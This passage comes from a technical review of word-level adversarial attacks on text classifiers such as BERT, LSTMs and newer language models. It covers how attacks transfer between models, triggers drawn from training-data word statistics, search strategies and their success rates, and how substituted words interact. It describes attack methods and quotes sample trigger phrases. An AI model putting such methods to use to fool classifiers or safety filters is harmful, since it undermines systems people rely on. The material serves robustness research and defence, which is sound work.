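If an attack also fools a different model, the cause is less likely to be a quirk of the first model. Yuan and colleagues measured how often this happens among 63 classifiers. They ran PWWS on one model at a time and tested 500 of the successful attacks on each of the others. The table gives average results on AG News, where "BERT" includes its close relatives RoBERTa and ALBERT.

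| Model the attack was made for | Also fools an LSTM | Also fools a BERT model |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 19.0% |
| BERT | 35.7% | 39.6% |

More than half of the attacks failed even on another model of the same kind, so much of what an attack exploits seems to be particular to one trained model. The way a model splits text into words, pieces of words or characters had the largest effect on whether an attack also worked on another model, followed by the model's architecture.

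Attacks made for several models at once transferred better because averaging removes effects specific to one model, much as searching over several texts removes effects specific to one text. The six-model rules from the same study also worked on XLNet, a self-attention model not used to create them. On SNLI, they fooled it 68.4% of the time without any queries, compared with 67.7% for TextFooler.

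The BERT models were harder to fool than the LSTMs with attacks made for other models. Song, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification*, found a less regular pattern. They used a text generator to produce triggers that read more like English than "zoning tapping fiennes". One trigger, "the accident forced the empty windows shut down", cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 89% to 27%.

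Song and colleagues found that triggers made for the LSTM lowered BERT's accuracy by 14 points on positive reviews and 51 points on negative ones. Triggers made for BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 points on positive reviews and 25 on negative ones. The LSTM was therefore more vulnerable on positive reviews and BERT on negative ones. Because there were so few triggers, these differences may also reflect which phrases the search happened to find.

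### Flaws that come from the training data

An LSTM and BERT process text very differently, so self-attention is unlikely to explain a weakness they share. They are often trained on the same data, though, and a word that appears mostly with one label in that data can mislead both.

Researchers measure this association with pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It compares how often a word appears with a label to how often it would if the two were unrelated:

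PMI(w, z) = log [ p(w, z) / (p(w) p(z)) ]

Suppose a third of all hypotheses are contradictions, but 90 of the 100 that contain "nobody" are. The ratio inside the brackets is 0.9 / 0.333 = 2.7, so the word is 2.7 times as common among contradictions as chance would predict. (The counts are invented.)

Wallace and colleagues found that their SNLI triggers were mostly words with a very high PMI for the wrong label, and "nobody" ranked first for contradiction. They then took trigger words directly from the PMI ranking instead of searching for them. Adding "no" to entailment hypotheses reduced one model's accuracy to 2.3%, and adding "tv" reduced it to 1.5%. A change in the sentence's meaning could explain some of the errors with "no", but not those with "tv".

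Yuan and colleagues ran a similar test with substitutions. They built a second set of rules from PMI alone, choosing synonyms that the training data associate with a different label. These rules fooled BERT on 19.7% of AG News texts and 45.1% of MR texts, compared with 33.0% and 58.3% for the general rules, which were based on model scores. Word counts in the training data therefore account for much of the general rules' success. The rest may come from the models or from how words combine in context.

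Some of Ribeiro and colleagues' rules may work for the same reason. Their model for answering questions about images often failed when "What" became "Which", and its training data contained no questions beginning with "Which". For movie reviews, replacing "movie" with "film" turned negative predictions positive, and the reverse replacement turned positive predictions negative. The classifier apparently treated "film" as slightly more favourable, perhaps because reviewers who use that word tend to write more positive reviews.

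A trigger extracted from attention connections can also come from a pattern in the training data. Hao and colleagues say entailment pairs are fragile because both models and data rely heavily on matching words. Their method shows which connections BERT used, but a different architecture trained on the same examples might learn the same shortcut through other parts.

### Which changes carry over

A change that fools a model in one set of texts works in another only if the two sets are similar. When Marzban and colleagues used word scores from IMDB reviews to attack Stack Overflow questions, the attack did worse than choosing words at random. Song and colleagues moved triggers between two sets of movie reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, and accuracy fell by 18 to 34 points even though the LSTMs were trained separately.

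The changes most likely to work in other texts of the same kind introduce a word strongly associated with another label in the training data. An attacker can add such a word without needing a particular word in the text to replace. But adding it is more likely to change the correct label than substituting a good synonym is, so in some apparent successes the model's new prediction may be right.

A synonym that a search found in a single text is much less likely to work in others. BERT's mistake when "jammed" replaced "enjoyed" gives little reason to expect the same mistake in other reviews, unless the search kept finding "jammed" or someone tried it elsewhere and it worked. Even a change that works in many texts may work for only one label. The best trigger flipped nearly all of BERT's correct entailment answers, but the best one for negative reviews flipped perhaps a fifth.

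## How the search decides which words are changed

The words that an attack changes in a text are rarely the only ones that would have fooled the model. Often many attacks would succeed, and the one the search returns depends on the order in which it tries the words, the substitutes it may use and when it stops.

### One text, many successful attacks

Take an invented review, "A charming story with lively dialogue and a strong cast", which a classifier correctly labels positive with a margin of 0.50. An attack may replace four of the words, each with one substitute. By the earlier formula, (T+1)^W − 1, this allows 2^4 − 1 = 15 altered texts. (Two substitutes per word would allow 80.) To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the effects of the substitutions add up:

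| Substitution | Fall in margin |
|---|---|
| charming → quaint | 0.55 |
| lively → brisk | 0.30 |
| strong → sturdy | 0.25 |
| story → tale | 0.10 |

The label flips if the total fall is more than 0.50. This happens in 10 of the 15 texts: the eight that contain "quaint", and the two that lack it but contain both "brisk" and "sturdy".

Only two of the ten are minimal flipping sets, meaning sets of substitutions that flip the label but no longer do so if the attacker undoes any one of them. One contains only "quaint", and the other contains "brisk" and "sturdy". The sets share no words, so two careful attackers could produce lists of weak words with no overlap for the same model and review.

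Real attacks can differ almost as much in which words they change. *Generating Textual Adversaries with Minimal Perturbation* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) shows four attacks that each made BERT label a negative Yelp review positive. The reviewer called the food lousy and overpriced but loved the beer.

| Attack | Original words it replaced |
|---|---|
| PWWS | I, understand, gone, I |
| TextFooler | hoopla, lousy, overall, beer |
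| BERT-Attack | understand, food, I |
| TAMPERS | food, food, gone |

TextFooler's list shares no words with any of the other three. The search explains only part of this, because the attacks also draw on different substitutes. BERT-Attack, for example, takes its substitutes from a language model's predictions for a hidden word. By contrast, all four attacks replaced "good" in a review of "a good film with a solid pedigree". TAMPERS, Zhao and colleagues' own attack, needed only that change (to "harmless"), while PWWS changed one more word, and TextFooler and BERT-Attack each changed four more.

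Some attacks are designed to find several solutions. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025) run the search until it finds a set number of altered texts that fool the model, usually ten, and then keep the one that a similarity model scores as closest in meaning to the original. Another rule for choosing among the ten could have produced a different list of changed words. However, many of the ten may not be valid attacks. People who checked a sample of the final texts, nearly all of which targeted one RoBERTa model, judged that only 7% preserved the original meaning.

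Liang and colleagues search for "pivot" words, which almost guarantee the original label as long as they stay in place, however the rest of the text changes. If several sets of words qualify, the program looks for the smallest. In a positive sentence about someone whose enthusiasm is "hard to resist", it chose "hard" and "resist". LimeAttack, which scores each word separately, chose "even" and "it".

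Ten volunteers generally found the pivot words more reasonable. But their judgment is weak evidence about the model, and replacing "hard" or "resist" can easily change the true label. The choice of words made only a moderate difference to the attack. When Liang and colleagues attacked an LSTM by changing randomly chosen words instead of the pivot words, the success rate fell from 16.8% to 13.7% on Yelp and from 50.6% to 46.0% on MR.

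### Changing only the search

Yoo and colleagues isolated the effect of the search by holding the model, the substitutes and the constraints fixed. They attacked BERT and an LSTM on 1,000 texts each from Yelp and SNLI and 500 from MR, with no limit on queries.

Their simplest searches go through the words once, in a fixed order, and put in the best substitute for each. The order can be random or based on each word's importance, measured by masking the word or from gradients. Greedy search, as they define it, is more thorough than TextFooler because at every step it tries every substitute at every position and keeps the best single change. Beam search does the same but carries forward the best few altered texts, so a change that looks second-best at first can still end up in the final text. Particle swarm optimisation keeps a population of 60 altered texts and repeatedly mixes them with the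 most successful ones.

The table gives their results for BERT on Yelp. The last two columns show results for substitutes taken from word embeddings (the space of word vectors), and the final column includes only reviews for which every search changed the model's prediction.

| Search | Success, embedding substitutes | Success, HowNet substitutes | Queries | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% | 72.3% | 61 | 8.18% |
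| Ranking by gradient | 33.2% | 77.6% | 55 | 6.16% |
| Ranking by masking | 33.2% | 92.3% | 187 | 6.48% |
| Greedy | 39.5% | 93.2% | 810 | 3.41% |
| Beam search, width 8 | 42.7% | 95.6% | 5,546 | 3.20% |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% | 96.6% | 20,279 | 6.61% |

Ranking the words by masking was only about three percentage points better than taking them in random order with embedding substitutes, but 20 points better with HowNet substitutes. Greedy search did nearly as well as beam search in both cases. Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on models like BERT may be approximately submodular, meaning that each further substitution tends to add less.

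The order in which words are changed affects success even though each of these searches can go on to change every word. One reason is that the altered text has to stay similar to the original, so a search that starts with words that have little effect may reach the similarity limit before the label flips. Another is that the effect of a substitution can depend on the ones before it.

Ranking the words can also work less well than changing them in random order. On SNLI with HowNet substitutes, random order fooled BERT 82.6% of the time, compared with 68.4% for the gradient ranking. Gradients may poorly predict the effect of replacing a whole word, and they don't account for which substitutes are available.

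Fazla and colleagues also found no ranking that was best everywhere. They compared masking with LIME, which removes random words from many copies of a text and fits a simple model to estimate how much each word matters. The attack succeeded against BERT on rumour detection 90% of the time with masking and 70% with LIME. On fact-checking, it succeeded 100% of the time with both rankings, and the texts altered using LIME stayed slightly closer to the originals.

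*Don't Search for a Search Method* (Berger, Riezler and colleagues, 2021) explains why the searches differ so little with embedding substitutes. Yoo and colleagues required a similarity of at least 0.9 between a word's vector and its substitute's. At that threshold, the average word in the vocabulary has only 0.72 possible substitutes, so a search has few options. A program that repeatedly picked words and substitutes at random fooled BERT on 17.3% of MR sentences, compared with 21.8% for beam search.

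When Berger and colleagues removed the constraints, the attacks' success rates became nearly equal, but the words they changed differed more. Beam search flipped the model's predictions on all the MR sentences by changing 8.9% of the words. Ranking by masking and random order both flipped 99.6%, but they changed 16.6% and 20.2% of the words, respectively. In a 20-word sentence, that is about two words for beam search and four for random order. Attacks with similar success rates can therefore suggest very different weaknesses in the model.

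The share of changed words also varies between attacks on newer models. When Liang and colleagues ran eight attacks on Gemma 3, the average share of changed words on Yelp ranged from 0.6% to 8.2%. Against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5, the range was only 1.6% to 3.1%. These comparisons are less controlled than the one by Yoo and colleagues, because each average covers whichever texts that attack flipped.

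### Changes that the flip did not need

To flip the same Yelp reviews, random order changed 8.18% of the words and beam search changed 3.20%, or about twelve words and five in a review of average length. Beam search may have found an entirely different set of words, so it doesn't follow that the attacker could undo seven of the twelve changes and keep the flip.

Suppose a search on the invented review happens to try "tale", then "sturdy", then "brisk", and the label flips after the third change. Only "tale" is superfluous, because undoing either of the other changes brings back the correct label. But changing "quaint" alone would have flipped the label, so the search made two more changes than the shortest attack.

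Searches that go through the words in a fixed order are especially likely to keep changes that had little effect, because they never go back. A change made early stays in the final text even if it barely lowered the margin, and anyone who reads the changed words as weak points will count that word as one.

The problem is smaller in short texts. On MR sentences that every search flipped, random order changed 10.1% of the words (roughly 2 per sentence) and beam search changed 7.2% (roughly 1.4).

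### Putting original words back

An attacker can remove unnecessary changes by restoring the original words one at a time, as long as the model still gets the label wrong. Several attacks do this, which considerably shortens the list of changed words.

TAMPERS first replaces words in order of importance until the label flips. It then restores the least important of the changed words and searches the other changed positions for new substitutes that keep the label wrong. If it finds some, it restores the next least important word. Zhao and colleagues report that against BERT on IMDB, TAMPERS changed 2.3% of the words, while PWWS, BERT-Attack and TextFooler changed between 5.1% and 8.7%. On MR, TAMPERS changed 9.6% and the others between 14.5% and 18.7%. Part of the gain may come from its substitutes, which combine WordNet and HowNet. TAMPERS also stops at the first word it can't restore, so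 it may miss others that it could.

HQA-Attack works from the opposite end. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *HQA-Attack*, start with random synonyms, as Guo and colleagues do, and then put back as many words as they can. Finally, they exchange the remaining substitutes for closer ones. They tested each step on Yelp against a convolutional network without self-attention:

| Version of the attack | Words changed |
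|---|---|
| Random start only | 38.6% |
| Closer substitutes, without restoring words | 19.3% |
| Restoring words, without closer substitutes | 7.9% |
| Full attack | 6.3% |

Restoring the original words accounted for most of the reduction in the number of words changed. Against BERT on Yelp, the full attack changed 6.8% of the words, while three other attacks with the same kind of random start changed between 9.6% and 10.4%.

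An attacker who sees only labels can also use a heavily altered text to learn which words matter. Changing one word of the original text reveals little because the label usually stays the same. In a text that already fools the model, putting one word back often restores the correct label, which suggests that the flip depended on that word. *TextHacker* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) keeps a running record of such results and uses it to decide which words to restore or swap next. Against BERT on IMDB, the attack changed 3.4% of the words with this record and 6.2% without it. Two earlier label-only attacks changed 4.8% and 5.1%. On MR, where there are few words to restore, the attack had no advantage.

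The order in which the attacker restores the original words can determine which words stay changed. Suppose the attacker starts from the invented review with all four words replaced and undoes "quaint" first. The total fall is then 0.65, so the label is still wrong. Undoing "tale" next leaves 0.55, and the attacker can't undo anything more, so "brisk" and "sturdy" stay changed. If the attacker instead undoes "tale", "sturdy" and "brisk", only "quaint" stays changed. Both results are minimal flipping sets, but the first has twice as many words.

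Earlier attacks set the order for restoring original words once per round. HQA-Attack recalculates the order after each restored word, choosing the restoration that brings the text closest in meaning to the original while the label stays wrong. When Liu and colleagues added this rule to an older attack, LeapAttack, the share of changed words fell slightly on all five datasets they tried, including from 8.8% to 8.1% on Yelp.

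HQA-Attack tends to remove the substitutes that damage the sentence most, so the final list of changed words depends partly on a separate model that compares sentences, and not only on the classifier under attack. Restoring original words can ensure that each remaining change is necessary in that particular attack, but it does not show how much each one contributed to flipping the classifier's prediction.

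### Which words people choose

People and programs attack the same model differently. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), 43 crowdworkers tried to fool a RoBERTa model by changing words in IMDB reviews. They produced 170 altered reviews and needed about 11 queries for each, compared with around 140,000 for an attack based on particle swarm optimisation. Their reviews read about as naturally as the programs' but preserved the sentiment less well.

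*Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin, 2022) analysed the altered reviews that other crowdworkers judged to have kept their sentiment. People chose much more common substitutes than the programs did. The word they replaced was typically about 1.8 times as frequent as its substitute, compared with 12 times for TextFooler. Words that carry sentiment made up 23% of people's replacements and 16% to 22% of those by four programs, though only the difference from the lowest program was statistically significant.

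People preferred to change words near the beginning and end of a review. Mozes and colleagues suggest this is because readers pay more attention to those parts. But the model's confidence fell by similar amounts wherever the changed word was. A list of the words people changed would therefore overrepresent the openings and endings of reviews because of how people read, rather than because the model is weaker there.

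The crowdworkers could also see each word's saliency, which is essentially the measure that TextFooler uses to rank words. Attacks on more salient words succeeded more often, but the correlation was only 0.26, which accounts for about 7% of the variation in success. Saliency had almost no relation to the order in which the crowdworkers chose words (a correlation of −0.05). These correlations may be weak because some important words have no usable substitute.

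### Words that cannot appear on the list

Some words are never changed because the attack's rules exclude them. Yoo and colleagues banned changes to stop words and allowed each word to change only once. HQA-Attack's random start changes only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. These attacks therefore won't reveal whether a model mishandles words such as "the" or "and".

Many more words are excluded because they lack synonyms. Berger and colleagues report that words with at least one substitute above the 0.9 threshold have 2.63 on average, while the average over all words is 0.72. So only about 27% of the vocabulary has any substitute, even before the checks on grammar and sentence similarity. If the top-ranked word has none, the search moves on to the next.

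Limits on the number of changes also filter the results. *Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (2025) describes a setting that caps how many words an attack may modify. Yu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if it changes less than 25% of the words. Liang and colleagues reduce the permitted share as the search uses up its queries, and they skip texts whose label rarely changes when the program masks random words. Such limits are most likely to exclude predictions that depend on many words at once.

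Beam search flipped the model's prediction on 21.8% of the MR sentences with the similarity thresholds in place, and on all of the sentences without them. Many of the extra flips are surely invalid, but strict thresholds also reject some fair substitutes. Some words are therefore missing from the list of changed words only because of where someone set the threshold, and replacing one of them may flip a prediction just as easily as replacing a word on the list.

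## Interaction effects among changed words

In the invented review with the charming story, the effects of the substitutions added up. "Brisk" lowered the margin by 0.30, "sturdy" by 0.25, and the two together by 0.55. This isn't guaranteed in a self-attention model, where two substitutions can lower the margin by more or less than the sum of their separate effects. When that happens, each word's effect depends on whether the other substitution is also made, so a list can't give a single effect for either word.

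### Attack utility and pairwise interaction

Let S be any subset of the substitutions in a successful attack that changes several words. The attack utility v(S) is the fall in margin when the attacker makes only the substitutions in S. With no substitutions, v is zero. The label flips when v(S) is larger than the original margin.

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020) use nearly the same measure for attacks on images in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability*. They define utility as the highest score for a wrong class minus the score for the correct class. Subtracting the unaltered image's utility from the altered image's utility gives the fall in margin.

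For two substitutions a and b, the interaction is the part of the joint effect that the separate effects leave over:

I(a, b) = v({a, b}) − v({a}) − v({b})

The interaction is called synergy when it is positive and redundancy when it is negative. When it is zero, the changed words' combined effect equals the sum of their separate effects, as in the invented review.

### Synergy and redundancy in one row of attention

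The three-word texts A and B from earlier are enough to produce both. Text B has strengths 6, 1 and 1, which determine each word's share of the attention, and contributions +1, 0 and 0, for a margin of 0.75. Text A differs only in its first word, which has strength 2, so we can treat A as B with one word substituted.

| Changes made to text B | Margin after | Fall in margin | Sum of separate falls | Interaction |
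|---|---|---|---|---|
| First word: strength 6 → 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | | |
| Third word: strength 1 → 3, contribution 0 → −1 | 0.30 | 0.45 | | |
| Middle word: the same change as the third | 0.30 | 0.45 | | |
| First and third | −0.17 | 0.92 | 0.70 | +0.22 |
| Middle and third | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.90 | −0.15 |

Changing the first and third words together flips the label, although neither change does so alone. Changing the middle and third words together reduces the margin to exactly zero. If the separate effects of those two changes had added up, the label would have flipped.

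A short formula shows where the interactions come from. Let D be the total strength of the original text and M its margin. Suppose a substitution changes the total strength by d and the sum of strength times contribution by n. Then the margin falls by

v = c / (D + d), where c = M·d − n

and for two substitutions

v({a, b}) = (c_a + c_b) / (D + d_a + d_b)

Each substitution keeps its own c, but they all share one denominator. In text B, D is 8. The first word's substitution has c = 1 and d = −4, and the other two each have c = 4.5 and d = 2.

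The new first word attracts less attention than the old one, which leaves more for the new third word. The third word's part of the fall grows from 4.5/10 = 0.45 to 4.5/6 = 0.75, while the first word's part shrinks by much less, from 0.25 to 0.17. The new middle and third words both attract more attention than the words they replace, so each reduces the other's share. In this simple model, the effects would add up exactly if no substitution changed the total strength, as with synonyms that draw as much attention as the original words.

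Both examples need only one layer, but a second layer adds another source of interaction. If an attacker changes two words, the attention score between them in the first layer contains a product of the two changes. That product can affect the [CLS] marker, which BERT uses to choose the label, only from the second layer onwards.

### Averaging over the other substitutions

With three or more substitutions, the interaction between two of them can depend on whether the attacker has made the others. The general formula compares the pair in a text where the substitutions in S are already in place:

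I(a, b | S) = v(S and a and b) − v(S and a) − v(S and b) + v(S)

Making all three changes to text B gives strengths of 2, 3 and 3 and lowers the margin by 1.25, to −0.50. If the middle word has already changed, the synergy between the first and third words is only 1.25 − 0.92 − 0.75 + 0.45 = 0.03, down from 0.22.

The Shapley interaction index summarises a pair in one number by averaging over the possible sets S. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness*, write it as an average in two steps. They first average over all sets of the same size, then over the sizes, each counting equally. With only one other substitution, the index is the mean of two values:

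| Pair in text B | Other word unchanged | Other word changed | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and middle | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
| First and third | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.125 |
| Middle and third | −0.15 | −0.33 | −0.242 |

The three indices average only 0.003, although every pair interacts. An attack with an average interaction near zero may therefore contain strong synergy and strong redundancy that cancel out.

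### Context and interaction are the same thing

Moving one term in the definition gives

I(a, b) = [v({a, b}) − v({a})] − v({b})

The bracket is the effect of b when a is already in place. If a turns text B into text A and b replaces the third word, the bracket is b's effect in text A, 0.67, and the last term is its effect in text B, 0.45. The difference, 0.22, is the synergy. So when a substitution works better in one text than in another, effects are failing to add up in the same way as when two substitutions reinforce each other within one attack.

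Any two texts of the same length differ by some set of substitutions, so if a model had no interactions between words, replacing a given word at a given position would lower the margin by the same amount in every text of that length. The replacement could still flip one text's label and not another's, but only because the texts started with different margins. So if a substitution's effect on the margin varies between these texts, the substituted word must interact with some of the words around it.

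The synonyms in one attack may still hardly affect one another, even if "jammed" has very different effects in two reviews. Two reviews can differ in nearly every word, while the five synonyms in a typical attack are supposed to stay close to the words they replace.

### Interaction depends on the scale

Suppose a model with two labels scores its predicted label for a text 2.0 above the other before the softmax. Two word substitutions each lower this margin by 1.2, and together they lower it by 2.4. Their effects add, so they don't interact on this scale. But either one alone leaves a margin of 0.8, and only the pair brings it below zero and changes the prediction.

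| What v measures | One substitution | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the raw margin | 1.2 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Fall in the margin between probabilities | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| Whether the label flips (0 or 1) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probabilities show synergy because the softmax flattens when a model is confident. The first change moves the text out of the flat region, so the second has more effect. The probability scale can also produce redundancy. If the raw margin starts at 0.5 and the same two changes lower it, their interaction on that scale is −0.18.

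If a minimal flipping set contains two words, that is no evidence that the model combines them in any special way. Each word's effect may just be too small to overcome the margin alone. In the invented review, "brisk" and "sturdy" flip the label only together, but their effects on the margin add up exactly.

Published results are hard to compare because studies measure interaction on different scales. Wang and colleagues use raw scores, and Ren and colleagues use the logarithm of a probability. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the increase in classification loss, the error that training tries to reduce. Most search programs use plain probabilities. Raw scores are the best choice for studying how a model combines words, because they are taken before the final softmax, which can add interactions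 of its own.

### Whether a transformer can simply add up words

*Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proves that a transformer, the type of model that includes BERT and GPT, cannot represent an additive model, in which each word has a fixed weight and the output is the sum of those weights.

The proof compares texts that repeat one word, such as "perfect" and "perfect perfect". Attention weights sum to one, so averaging identical value vectors returns the same vector however many there are. The transformer's output therefore stays the same, while an additive model's output would rise with each repetition. The argument works for any number of layers.

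The proof leaves out the vectors that encode each word's position. Leemann and colleagues argue that these vectors make little difference in practice. To test this, they trained ordinary models on artificial texts built from ten words, with labels that followed an additive rule. When the texts repeated "perfect", the models' outputs stayed almost constant.

This argument doesn't prove that substitutions must interact, because it depends on texts of different lengths, and replacing a word keeps the length the same. If every word had the same strength, attention would take a plain average, which is additive for texts of a fixed length.

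Leemann and colleagues' alternative formula is more useful evidence. It gives each word two numbers, an importance and a value, and weights the values by a softmax over the importances. This has the same form as the three-word example, with the exponential of the importance as the strength. They used the formula to predict how real models' outputs would change when up to ten random words were removed from a text. Its error was up to 70% smaller than the closest competing method's.

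A formula that includes interactions between words can thus describe these models considerably better than methods that give each word one score. But this test also changed the length of the texts, and additive scores should do worst when length changes. The advantage might be smaller in a test that substitutes words.

### Diminishing returns

*Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* (Lei, Wu and colleagues, 2019) makes the best theoretical case for mild interactions. It examines when the attack problem is submodular, which means that a change never adds more to a larger set of changes than to a smaller set contained in it. In a submodular attack, no two changes have synergy, whatever else the attacker has changed, but they can still be redundant.

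Submodularity limits how far greedy search can fall short of the best attack. Suppose the best attack changes m words. If returns diminish, the best single change at each step closes at least 1/m of the remaining gap between the greedy attack and the best one. After m steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/m)^m of its original size, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. Greedy search therefore achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the largest possible fall in margin, and at least 67% when m is five.

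This applies to thorough greedy search, not to TextFooler's fixed ranking, and it doesn't guarantee a flip. If the margin is 0.75 and the best five-word attack would lower it by 1.0, greedy search could lower it by only 0.67 and fail.

Lei and colleagues prove their results for two simplified text classifiers, both without the final softmax. They define the attack's result slightly differently from v(S). They choose a set of positions, make the best permitted replacement at each, and measure the score of the wrong label the attack targets.

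The first classifier is a convolutional network, which applies a set of filters to short windows of words and keeps only each filter's largest response. The windows must not overlap, the final weights must not be negative, and replacements must never lower a filter's response. Under these conditions, diminishing returns seem natural, because once one change has raised a filter's largest response, a change elsewhere matters only if it raises that response further.

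This reasoning is clearest when each window contains a single word. When a window contains two words, the stated conditions seem to allow changing both to have a larger effect than the sum of the separate effects. Suppose a filter's largest response is 1.5, from one window, and its response to a second window is 0. Changing either word in the second window adds 1 to that window's response. One change leaves the filter's largest response at 1.5, but both together raise it to 2.0. The theorem therefore appears to need at least one more condition.

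The second classifier is a recurrent network, which reads one word at a time and keeps a running summary. Lei and colleagues assume that the summary is a single number, that its weights are positive, and that it passes through a function that rises ever more slowly. Each changed word then has less effect when other changes have already raised the total. But the LSTM in their experiments had a summary of 512 numbers, and the usual functions in neural networks do not rise ever more slowly over their whole range.

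Neither proof covers self-attention, and the synergy in text B shows that even a single row of attention can violate submodularity. The case for approximate submodularity in transformers rests on how well greedy search did in the tests by Yoo and colleagues.

### What better searches find

Beam search succeeds more often than greedy search, and its advantage is larger against BERT than against the LSTM. In Yoo and colleagues' tests on Yelp and MR, a beam of eight raised the success rate by 1.2 to 6.4 percentage points against BERT and by 0.2 to 2.3 points against the LSTM, depending on the substitutes. If the effects of substitutions were purely additive, and nothing else limited the choice, greedy search would already find the best set and beam search could not improve on it. These results are consistent with interactions that are stronger in a self-attention model but rarely strong enough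 to make greedy search fail.

Gains from beam search could overstate or understate the interaction between changed words. Under the similarity limit, one substitution can block another, so beam search could gain an advantage even if the effects on the margin added up perfectly. But beam search also makes one change at a time. If two changes did nothing separately but flipped the label together, a beam of eight would probably discard both after the first step. Small gains therefore don't rule out strong synergy.

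Searching for combinations directly should be better at finding such pairs. Lei and colleagues built an attack that uses gradients to choose up to five words at a time, then tries combinations of replacements for them. They tested it on a convolutional network against a greedy attack that changes one word at a time. Both attacks used the same replacements and could change up to 20% of the words.

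| Dataset | One word at a time | Up to five words together |
|---|---|---|
| News articles, real or fake | 28.4% | 45.4% |
| Emails, spam or not | 24.9% | 45.3% |
| Yelp | 45.0% | 55.9% |

These are large gains, but synergy may not be the main reason for them. Lei and colleagues left dropout switched on during the attack, so the network randomly ignored 5% of its units each time it scored a text. They point out that this noise easily hides the effect of changing one word, but not the effect of changing five. The test also provides no direct evidence about self-attention.

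### Attacks that change only one word

Many successful attacks contain no interaction among changed words because they change only one. Xu and colleagues counted how often this happened when three existing attacks fooled BERT:

| Attack | One-word share on AG News | One-word share on MR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 17.0% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 35.8% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 38.6% | 66.2% |

The counts that Fazla and colleagues report for their beam search imply that about 36% of its attacks changed only one word, across several models and misinformation tasks. On long news articles, however, the same method changed an average of 4.8% of the words, or nearly a hundred words in an article of about 2,000.

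One substitution can probably flip a larger share of texts than these counts suggest, since searches often keep unnecessary changes. The share also depends on which replacements the attack allows. When Xu and colleagues counted only TextFooler's one-word successes, its success rate was on average 38 percentage points lower across eight experiments. Their own attack, SP-Attack, can put one of the fifty words with high flip capability almost anywhere in a text. It fooled BERT on 82.7% of AG News texts, compared with 65.2% for TextFooler with any number of changes. People judged that SP-Attack had preserved the label in 87% of the news texts they checked and 93% of the movie reviews.

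Xu and colleagues also define ρ, a measure of robustness to one-word changes. They pair every correctly labelled sentence with every word in the model's vocabulary, and ρ is the share of pairs in which the word cannot flip the label at any position. It equals one minus the words' average flip capability. For BERT, ρ was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on MR, so a vocabulary word could, on average, flip the labels of about 9% of the news texts and 16% of the movie reviews. These figures include changes that alter a text's meaning.

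As a defence, Xu and colleagues retrained BERT and DistilBERT on texts with one changed word. Ordinary attacks, which may change several words, then succeeded less often in 20 of 24 comparisons. This is some evidence that attacks with several changed words also exploit weaknesses to single-word changes. If those attacks had relied mainly on special combinations of words, this retraining should have helped less.

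A study by Xu and colleagues in *Expert Systems* is probably the best empirical argument that interactions among changed words are often mild, although it did not measure them. It was published in 2025, but its models are of BERT's generation. Even in a one-word attack, the changed word can interact with the unchanged ones.

### Interaction and transfer in image attacks

Research on images suggests another reason to measure interaction, which is that it may predict whether an attack transfers to other models.

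An image attack usually changes many pixels by tiny amounts, so computing every interaction would take far too long. Wang and colleagues found a shortcut for the average over all pairs. For n changes, it is

average interaction = 1/(n − 1) × average over i of [v(all) − v(all except i) − v({i})]

The bracket compares a change's effect when all the others are in place with its effect alone. For an attack that changes five words, the formula needs 12 versions of the text instead of all 32. It gives 0.003 for the three changes to text B, the same as averaging the pairs one by one, so it also hides interactions that cancel out.

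Wang and colleagues attacked four image networks using different attack settings, kept the total size of the changes the same, and tested the attacks on other networks. Attacks with more interaction tended to transfer less well. They then added a penalty for interaction to the attack, dividing each image into a 16-by-16 grid to make the computation manageable. The penalty raised the rate at which attacks made for the network DenseNet-201 fooled another network, Inception-v4, from 37.6% to 63.0%.

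Their explanation is that an attack refined over many steps fits the network it was made for too closely. Its changes come to depend on one another in ways that work only on that network. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that multi-step attacks produce more interaction than single-step attacks.

The penalty didn't always help. When Wang and colleagues made attacks for three networks at once, it lowered the success rate against two of the seven networks they tested. One of these drops, from 99.9% to 94.1%, was on a network the attacks were made for, so some loss there fits their explanation.

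Zhang and colleagues extended the work to twelve existing methods for making image attacks transfer better. The methods are based on quite different ideas, but they prove that all of them reduce interaction. They also found that parts of some methods can increase interaction, and removing these parts usually improved transfer further. These results make it less likely that the link between lower interaction and better transfer is a coincidence, but they don't show that lower interaction is the only reason the methods work.

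Ren and colleagues examined interactions between parts of the image itself, not between the changes made to it. They found that attacks mainly disturb interactions that depend on many other pixels, while those that depend on only a few are fairly stable. If text models behaved similarly, attacks would mostly disturb how words combine across a whole text, and their effects would be hard to reproduce in another text. All three image studies come from the same research group, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

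No published study of text attacks, including work from 2025 and 2026 on larger language models, appears to have tested whether less interaction means better transfer. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) describes text studies that examined other influences on transfer, such as a model's architecture and which models an attack is made for. The image results may not apply to text, because a text attack makes a few large changes instead of thousands of tiny ones.

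The closest evidence is that general replacement rules from Yuan and colleagues transferred well to XLNet. The researchers chose each substitution without considering how it would combine with others, which fits the image results. But averaging over many texts and six models could explain the good transfer even if low interaction played no part.

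## Dividing the credit for a joint attack among its words

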